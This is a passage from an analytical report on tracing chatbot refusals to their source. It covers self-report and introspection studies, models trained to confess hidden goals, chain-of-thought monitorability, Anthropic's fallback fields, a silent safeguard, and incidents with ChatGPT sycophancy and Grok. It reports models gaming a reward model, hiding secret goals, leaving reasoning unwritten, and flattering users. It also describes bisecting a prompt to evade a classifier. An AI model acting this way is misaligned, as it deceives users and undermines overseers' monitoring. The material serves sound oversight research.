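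The hardest test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a habit. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another model had learned dozens of habits to get high scores from a reward model. With the adapter, it described 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores, which is what a user asking why it behaves a certain way would want to know.

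The adapter can also make false reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that it missed some of their seven implanted behaviors entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter, which also uses the fine-tuning data, detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

These methods work best for recent changes. When Shenoy and colleagues gave a model a habit after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of its answers. The rate was 8% to 10% when the model already had the habit before they trained the adapter. The refusals that users ask about usually fall in this second group, because they are part of the chatbot's normal behavior. Even with a correct description of a general habit, such as "I refuse requests about passwords", the user would not know whether that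 habit caused this refusal.

### Detecting planted states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", added it to the model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It often named the concept before writing anything else related to it, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

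Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The second requirement closely resembles Šekrst's causation condition. The experiment meets both requirements because the researcher controls the state. But the models usually failed, and Lindsey warns that they may have made up the other details in their reports, such as how the injected thought felt.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such a model recognizes tampering specifically. It may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials in which they pushed the model toward a concept through the prompt alone, without tampering with its internal states. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when given explicit instructions to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

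Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed the internal states of the base version of OLMo 3 32B for one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they disturbed the first layer, but only 37.7% when they did so a few layers later. Guessing would give 11.1%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states was right 99.1% of the time, and it beat guessing even when the model's weights were random. The disturbance is so easy to detect that finding it is weak evidence that a model can report anything subtler.

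A trained refusal is much subtler than a planted thought, because the model's weights normally produce it and there is no unusual event to detect. A model could become very good at detecting planted thoughts and still be unable to identify which training stage made it refuse.

### Training models to admit misconduct

A model may also have the right information and hide it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a second goal, which the system prompt told it to keep confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though that airline's flights cost far more.

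The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned version nearly always admitted having one, and almost never claimed to have one when it did not. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. Training on simple factual errors had made the model more honest in a very different situation. OpenAI has tried a related method called confessions, in which a model follows its answer with a separate report on whether it complied with its instructions. Training rewards that report only for honesty.

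Li and colleagues put the secret goal in the system prompt, where the model could read it, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. They caution that the results might not carry over to goals learned in training, which a model may be unable to put into words. The method might make an airline's chatbot tell a passenger that the airline had forbidden a topic, which would be a useful component-level signal. But deployers may object, because when a user contradicted the system prompt, the fine-tuned model followed the prompt in 61% of cases, down from 72%.

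### When the reasoning cites a policy

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some cite a rule when they refuse. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the training method behind this, which teaches a model to recall the relevant safety policies and reason about them. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B this way. In an example from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), a user asks how to equip a fentanyl laboratory. The model's reasoning labels the request as disallowed content and refers to a policy on "Illicit behavior".

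Such a citation is good evidence that post-training taught the model about the policy, since a base model would hardly refer to its developer's rules by name. It doesn't establish whether the policy caused the refusal. To test how the reasoning as a whole affects answers, Yamaguchi and colleagues had four open models write five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five answers for each line of reasoning. Answers based on the same reasoning varied much less than answers based on different reasoning, which indicates that the reasoning mattered. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused, although this model refused most requests anyway.

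However, a sentence in the reasoning can affect the answer even if nobody would cite it as a reason. Given the same request each time, a smaller model based on Llama nearly always helped when its reasoning began with "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". It mostly refused when the reasoning began with "trying to figure out how to educate someone" on the subject, and always refused when it began by noting that "someone is asking me". None of these openings mentions a rule. To test whether citing a policy led to a refusal, researchers would have to remove the citation, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still refused.

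The answer may also be determined before the model writes anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model needs written text as working memory for long chains of reasoning. Recognizing that a request is dangerous probably doesn't require a long chain, so citing a policy could be a way of justifying the answer afterward.

Recent results make this more of a concern. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to refuse a request for stolen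 passwords is surely easier than solving those problems, so a model could probably do that without writing out its reasoning too.

Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, which is much longer than the reasoning behind a refusal usually is. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to stronger unwritten reasoning, and finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit their real reasons in normal use. Still, a policy citation from a 2026 model is weaker evidence that the policy caused the answer than the same citation from an older model that needed to write down more of its reasoning.

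### What a model cannot know unless someone tells it

A model can't directly detect that an outside filter acted. A classifier may block a request before it reaches the model, or it may block the output, which may have been a full and helpful answer. When the user then asks why the model refused, the model's input includes only what the deployer's software kept of the conversation, and the model may give a made-up reason for a decision it didn't make.

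A fallback model faces a similar problem, because it may have to explain a refusal that another model wrote. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models have a limited ability to recognize words they didn't write. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal states, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So the model was checking its earlier states to some extent. But a sensible refusal from a similar model would probably be much harder for it to recognize as another's than an out-of-place word.

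A model gives its name because training examples or the system prompt included it, since the weights contain no version number that the model can look up. The name can be wrong if a deployer changes the model but not the prompt. Similarly, Lindsey points out that models that correctly call themselves transformers (the standard design for language models) may do so only because they learned the phrase.

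A model's training data is no easier for it to report. The model has no list of the documents it learned from or the stages in which it saw them, even if it can recite one. OLMo 2's false statement about its knowledge cutoff shows how a model can learn a claim about its training data from that data and then repeat it.

Deployers could solve part of this by giving the model the component record as text. A chatbot that reads "a filter blocked the previous answer" can explain this to the user in plain language and answer follow-up questions. Its explanation would then be based on the record, and anyone with access to the record could check it.

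### Why asking can still be worthwhile

Asking takes one message and requires no base model, training data or technical knowledge. Unlike a TuCo score, the answer is a sentence the user can understand, and it can suggest what to do next. It is also sometimes accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that models' explanations generally help people and other models predict the explaining model's behavior, despite misleading cases like the income prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same data. This fits poorly with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that such training helped only with the behavior it covered and also changed that behavior.

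Users can test some explanations. If a chatbot's stated reason for refusing is that the purpose of the request was unclear, the user can state the purpose and ask again. If the chatbot then helps, the explanation was useful, whether or not it correctly described how the model produced the refusal. If it refuses again and gives a new reason, the user has reason to trust the next explanation less. A deployer can run the same test on thousands of logged refusals and measure how often supplying the missing information changes the outcome. The results would show which kinds of explanation are reliable enough to display.

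## What deployed systems already report about each response

A chatbot can tell a user that a filter blocked the previous answer only if the deployer's software has that information. Anthropic provides it for Claude in some detail. When a deployer's software sends Claude a request through the API, the response includes fields that show how it ended and which model wrote it. People who use Anthropic's own apps see a short notice instead. These fields and notices are an incomplete component record.

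### The fields in a blocked response

Every response from Claude has a stop reason, a field that records why the text ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values. The value is "end_turn" when the answer ends normally, "max_tokens" when it reaches the deployer's length limit, and "refusal" when a safety classifier stops it.

A refusal also comes with a category and usually a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic suggests that deployers show the explanation to users, but warns them not to build software around its wording, which can change. The category is more stable and has five named values:

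| Category | What the request seems to involve | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and similar attacks | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

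The billing column also gives weak evidence of how often the classifiers are wrong, which the response itself doesn't show. Anthropic charges for blocks in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026, so a deployer might suspect a mistake sooner when the category is "cyber" than when it is "bio". The evidence is weak because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request was outside what the classifier should cover. Its Fable models deliberately block a lot of legitimate biology research, so Anthropic wouldn't count a block on a vaccine researcher's request in that area as a false positive, even though the researcher would consider it a mistake.

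The API reports a blocked request as successful rather than as a technical error, whether it was sent alone or in a batch. A company that monitors only its error rate could therefore miss thousands of blocked answers.

### When another model takes over

A deployer can have the API retry a blocked request on a different model. Either Anthropic picks the model according to the category, or the deployer lists up to three models. The table below explains the main lines of a sample response from Anthropic's documentation, in which a deployer requested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered.

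| Line in the response | What it records |
|---|---|
| `"model": "claude-opus-4-8"` | Opus 4.8 wrote the answer |
| `"type": "fallback"` | One model handed over to another at this point |
| `"from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"}` | Fable 5 is the model that stopped |
| `"to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"}` | Opus 4.8 is the model that continued |
| `"trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}` | A cybersecurity classifier caused the handover |
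| `"type": "text"` | The answer itself follows |
| `"stop_reason": "end_turn"` | Opus 4.8 finished its answer normally |
| `"stop_details": null` | The final attempt has no refusal to explain |
| `"type": "message"`, `"output_tokens": 0` | In the usage record, Fable 5's attempt produced no text |
| `"type": "fallback_message"`, `"output_tokens": 264` | Opus 4.8's attempt produced 264 tokens |

The stop reason describes only the last attempt, so software that checked only the stop reason would treat this as an ordinary answer. The block would be visible only in the handover marker and the usage record.

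Two models can also write parts of the same answer. If a classifier interrupts the response while it is appearing on the user's screen, the second model continues from the existing text, and the marker shows where it began. If the deployer asked for the complete answer at once, the API discards the unfinished text and the second model starts from the beginning. The response then looks as if Fable 5 wrote nothing, although the usage record still includes Fable 5's tokens.

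Sometimes the second model is overloaded and can't take the request. The API then returns the original refusal and adds a field containing a recommended model to try directly. The user sees this refusal partly because computing capacity was short, but a deployer who ignored the extra field would attribute it entirely to the classifier.

Anthropic has made this record more complete since it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Bricken and colleagues wrote in their launch-day guide that a streamed answer did not show a retry if the block came before any output. According to the current documentation, such an answer now starts with a handover marker. The marker in the launch-day guide also lacked the line with the trigger, so it recorded the handover but not which classifier had caused it.

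### What users of the apps see

Automatic model switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The app then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model.

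The label showing which model wrote an answer is useful because a user who knows that Opus 4.8 wrote a disappointing answer won't blame Fable 5 for it. ChatGPT's router, by contrast, began switching models without notifying users.

Requests for the model's internal reasoning are an exception, because Anthropic blocks them without trying another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can still ask "why did you do that?" They get a new explanation, and deployers can get a summary of the reasoning, but neither can read the original text. This component-level safeguard therefore prevents them from checking whether the reasoning cited a policy before the model refused, which could help explain a trained refusal.

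### What the fields leave out

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model itself as standard text responses and reserves the stop reason "refusal" for classifiers. If Claude writes "I can't help with that" because post-training taught it to, the stop reason is therefore probably "end_turn", the same as for an ordinary answer, and the deployer's software would have to read the text to detect the refusal.

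Bricken and colleagues had given a different description, in which trained refusals and classifier blocks share the same stop reason. The newer description is more likely to be right for current models. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, also defines "refusal" as a classifier stepping in. Because the two descriptions can't both fit the same behavior, a deployer with records from June should test some known cases before comparing those records with later ones.

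The missing entry can distort a deployer's statistics. Suppose a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 takes over and declines in its own words. Anthropic's example code would count the request as served by the fallback model because the stop reason is "end_turn", even though the user would still have no answer.

Even for a classifier block, the category and the explanation can both be empty. Anthropic describes this as a normal and permanent result for refusals that match none of the named categories. In that case, the deployer can tell the user that a classifier acted but not what triggered it.

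Later messages in the same conversation are harder to interpret. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests straight to the model that answered, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. These answers have no handover marker because no model declined the request. A user who asks about malware and, half an hour later, for a presentation title could get the title from the weaker model. The deployer can detect this from the model's name and the usage record, but has to go back to the earlier message to find the category.

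The user may not have written the text that caused the block. Claude's classifiers check everything the model reads, including remembered information, files and search results. If the airline's chatbot looked up a storm and one of the web pages also contained instructions for an attack on airport computers, that page might trigger the classifier. The response would give "cyber" as the category, but none of the documented fields identifies the passage, so the passenger wouldn't know why a question about the weather was blocked.

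The deployer's own instructions are a common cause of blocks in the "reasoning_extraction" category. A system prompt that tells the model to fill in a "scratchpad" section before it answers can be enough to trigger one. The deployer can look for the cause by removing parts of the text and resending the request, but has to pay for each blocked attempt in this category.

The fields also lack the classifier's version. Anthropic changed its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, first in its own products and later on other companies' cloud platforms. Until the later change, the same question to the same model could have led to an answer on one platform and a fallback on another. Anthropic also mentions using signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce mistaken blocks. An investigator trying to reproduce a block would need the date, the platform and perhaps the account as well as the response.

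Unlike Anthropic, which uses a single value, Strands Agents has separate stop reasons for content that a safety mechanism filtered, a guardrail policy that stopped the model, and a refusal by a streaming classifier. Deployers typically set up guardrails themselves, so they could respond to the guardrail stop reason by changing their own settings. None of the stop reasons in the Strands list represents a trained refusal either. AWS, which sells access to Claude through Bedrock, passes on Anthropic's category and explanation in the same form.

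### A restriction without a notice

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Mythos 5, for a few vetted partners, and Fable 5, for the public, with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing and safeguards, states that both forms have the same weights. Any difference between their answers must therefore come from the components around the model, so users would expect to find it in the component record.

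The launch announcement listed three areas in which classifiers would send requests to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by extracting its reasoning. It said users would be told whenever this happened. The system card described a fourth area, in which a different safeguard would apply and users would not be told.

Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026) reproduced the original. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining software or designing specialized chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were. The passage listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt before the model read it, adding a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's hidden states in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient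 fine-tuning (which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged).

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It expected Claude to "still respond helpfully" otherwise, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The system card gave two reasons for the restriction. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such a rule mainly restrains people willing to follow it.

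All three methods would be easy to log, because a server that edits a prompt, adds a vector or loads extra weights for one request can record that it did so. The extra weights combine the two things a provenance signal might report, since their effect comes from training but switching them on is an event in the software. Without such a log entry, the response would presumably have listed the model as Fable 5, which would have been correct but still misled the user about what they were getting.

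### The reaction and the reversal

The passage provoked an angry response within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

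Howard's objection would apply to a disclosed restriction too. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, separates it from the complaint about secrecy. Its author asked friends who do AI safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. These friends were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all, although Anthropic had meant to affect very few people.

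On June 10, Anthropic apologized for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas, and the API would return a reason. The launch-day guide had listed only three refusal categories, none for AI development. By mid-June, Anthropic had added "frontier_llm" to its documentation.

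Probably few people saw the new notices at first. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 because of a US export-control directive and restored it on July 1 (Zieminski, 2026).

Press accounts differ on what the hidden safeguard did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 sent requests to a lesser model without telling users, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported much the same. The original system card ruled out rerouting. Rerouting would have been a smaller problem for the provenance record, because listing the correct model name would have revealed it.

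The accounts also differ on whom the safeguard targeted. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* described the targets as users trying to train competing models. The system card defined them by the subject of the request, so the safeguard could also have affected a student or safety researcher with the same question. Anthropic later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it wanted, for example, to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. That may well have been part of the motive, but the system card described a broader concern about other AI developers.

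### What evaluators could correct for

Independent testers had trouble with Fable 5 even where its safeguards were visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they handled its fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and it counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score.

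Both scores are correct. The higher one measures what a deployer with fallback switched on would get, and the lower one measures how often Fable 5 itself answered correctly. Testers could calculate both because the API had recorded every refusal. Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so for a test called Agents' Last Exam, it took a tedious search of the logs to find out which model had done what.

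If Fable 5 had done badly on a task about distributed training while the hidden safeguard was in place, a tester could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had limited it. The 0.03% estimate offers little reassurance because it is an average over all traffic, and a test of AI research skills would consist largely of the kind of request the safeguard targeted.

The damage might also have looked like an ordinary fault. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced signs of apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in those signs with the version it launched. Still, an outside tester who saw such failures without knowing about the safeguard would reasonably have reported them as a weakness of the model.

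### Does a notice help attackers?

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests.

Probing works because an attacker can see from the notice whether each attempt triggered the classifier. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 sentences and one of them is the trigger. The attacker sends half of the prompt, checks for the notice, and keeps whichever half contains the trigger. Repeating this about ten times isolates the sentence, which the attacker can then reword until the notice disappears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions an automated method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly changes prompts according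 to whether a classifier flags them. If the classifier's only effect is a slightly worse answer, the attacker needs many more attempts to learn anything.

An honest deployer would use the same procedure to find which part of a system prompt is causing false alarms, so the notice can't help honest deployers without also helping dishonest ones.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much secrecy would achieve. One thought a well-funded competitor could recognize the weakened answers within a few hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's unrestricted work in this field would have nothing to compare them with. The reply seems stronger when a competitor is judging a single answer. But a competitor could also compare Fable 5 with other models on tasks whose results are easy to measure, such as the speed of a piece of code, and an unexpectedly poor result would be a clue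 that the answers had been weakened.

The post includes another objection to Anthropic's reasoning. If hidden safeguards resist attack better, it would make sense to use them for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a successful attack could do more harm, but Anthropic used visible safeguards for both.

A visible safeguard seems to need a wider margin, at least at first. Mowshowitz estimated that around 5% of ordinary requests set off Fable 5's launch classifiers, more than 150 times the estimate for the hidden safeguard. The two figures cover different subjects, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much of the difference was due to visibility. But Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. One reader of the LessWrong post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and found the work so good that they would not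 have known about the switch without the notice.

That case can support either side. The mistaken fallback did little harm, which makes a broad visible filter easier to accept. But the case also shows that an experienced user may not notice a weaker answer, so users could not be expected to report a hidden filter's mistakes. Developers need those reports to make their classifiers more accurate. Without them, a hidden filter could also expand to more subjects, and outsiders would notice at most a vague decline in quality.

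Mowshowitz argues that suspicion can do more damage than the restriction itself, so the number of restricted requests is a poor measure of the harm. This would happen if 0.03% of requests were affected but people worried about 3% of them. He would rather have a visible switch to Opus 4.8 ten times as often. The 3% is only an illustration, but some researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 for any of their work, which suggests that the effect was real.

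Later events also weaken the case for secrecy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In August, two months after the launch, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could see the notices throughout. By September, the classifier for AI development was also among those with the fewest false positives, although Anthropic's documentation gives no figure.

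So the broad filters were largely a temporary drawback of releasing the model early. These results don't show how much attackers learned from the notices in the meantime, and Anthropic might not know either. But a hidden safeguard would have harmed users and testers for as long as it was in place.

A developer could also delay the notice, telling each organization at the end of the month how many of its requests had been restricted and in which category. An attacker would then wait weeks for feedback, and a tester could still correct a result before publishing it. A monthly report would do little for a user who needs to know today whether to trust an answer, but it would be much better than no notice.

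### No field for the training stage

None of these records shows whether pretraining or post-training shaped an answer. The handover marker can show that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5, but not why Opus 4.8 answered as it did. Ai2's OLMoTrace comes closest among the tools already available to users, but it shows training text that matches an answer without establishing that the text caused it.

Even a complete component record would miss suppression done through training. As Mowshowitz points out, every AI company trains its models to suppress some kinds of output without telling users, and the companies often don't know exactly what they have suppressed. Anthropic could have trained Fable 5 from the start to give weak answers about pretraining software. No classifier would have acted, and the server would have switched on no vector or extra weights. Users would have received the same poor help,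 but the log would have shown the right model, an unaltered prompt and the stop reason "end_turn". An investigator would have had to look for the cause in the training data and the checkpoints.

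## Incidents in which developers looked for the source of a behavior

When a chatbot starts behaving strangely, its developer sometimes searches the prompts, rewards and training data for the cause. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of such searches. Most of the searches began with a pattern across many answers, so the accounts also show how much a provenance signal attached to a single answer could have helped.

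### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

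ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have appeared more evenly.

The company next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy style, and it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

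According to OpenAI, the habit spread because the reward favored mentions of creatures, the model produced more of them, and some of its outputs then became training examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

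The evidence for the personality setting's role is strong, because GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often when OpenAI retired "Nerdy" in March 2026. The evidence for the reward's role is less direct, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without it. Comparing outputs for the same task does, however, rule out the task's subject as an explanation.

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces, also covers pigeons and any other animal that isn't clearly relevant. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so users can send the same request with and without it and compare the responses.

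A label identifying the personality would have helped users understand about two-thirds of the goblin mentions, but it would not have explained the rest. A training-stage signal would probably have correctly indicated post-training, but OpenAI would still have had to find the responsible reward among many. The signal might also have indicated different stages for different models, because reinforcement learning seems to have created the habit, but GPT-5.5 could also have learned it from examples in its fine-tuning data.

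### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT began to flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized a problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI knew the behavior had arrived with the update, but it was harder to tell which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user feedback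 probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment that involved retraining the model without one of the changes. The rollback could show that the update caused the behavior, but not how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, so information ChatGPT had stored about a user may have affected some of the flattering answers.

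Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests and the users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

The most useful signal would have been the exact version of the model, especially because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. A user who received lavish praise for a poor business plan on April 26 could have seen that the praise came from a new version. The record would also have needed the version of the system prompt, because within a few days users got answers from the new model with its original prompt, the new model with a corrected prompt, and the restored model.

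To find out what had gone wrong, OpenAI had to compare the update with the previous release. Comparing it with the base model would have been much less helpful, because both versions had gone through post-training and so probably differed greatly from the base model.

### Grok's prompts and the code around them

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, went wrong several times in 2025. In February, it briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

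On May 14, Grok's answers to unrelated questions, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes an answer that gave a baseball player's statistics and then a monologue about attacks on white farmers. CNBC asked Grok whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, and its answer was no. But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported xAI's finding that someone had bypassed its review process and added an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. A log of the system prompt would have shown the added instruction immediately, and xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

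A more serious incident began on July 7. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a user. xAI said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that a change to code outside the model had added outdated instructions to Grok's input for 16 hours. xAI looked for the harmful lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and testing the system again. It blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. These instructions led Grok to imitate hateful posts in a thread.

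Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). If xAI's account is right, the lines that mattered most came from the surrounding code, though anyone reading the published prompt might have suspected this instruction instead. A component record would therefore need the complete text that reached the model, because the published prompt may be only part of it.

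Musk gave a different explanation within a day of xAI's statement. He said his team had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Wendling, *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism*, 2025). Several members of Congress had already asked xAI in a letter why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights, rather than just inadequate moderation after training (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, 2025). In its reply, xAI called the incident "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported.

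Both explanations could be partly right. xAI's ablations changed the instructions and presumably kept the same model, so they could show that certain lines triggered the posts, but not whether another model would have reacted to them the same way. To test this, xAI could have given the complete July 7 input to Grok's base model, an earlier version of Grok and other companies' models. If only the current Grok had praised Hitler, its training would have been an important part of the cause.

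Grok generated its own explanation, that "Elon's recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters". The members of Congress used this claim in their first question to Musk. It sounded credible because Musk had announced improvements a few days earlier, but xAI attributed the behavior to added instructions, not weakened filters. Nothing suggests that Grok had special knowledge of what had changed.

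That same month, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder noted that Grok's system prompt did not instruct it to do this, and that users could see the searches in its written reasoning. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A log of searches would have immediately identified the source of these answers, but would not have explained why the model searched for Musk's views. The reason probably involved its training.

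Publishing the prompts allowed outsiders to run their own tests. According to The Decoder, The New York Times gave Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it took a position. This is good evidence that the prompt affected Grok's political answers, and the newspaper obtained it without access to the training data.

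### Blackmail in fictional dilemmas

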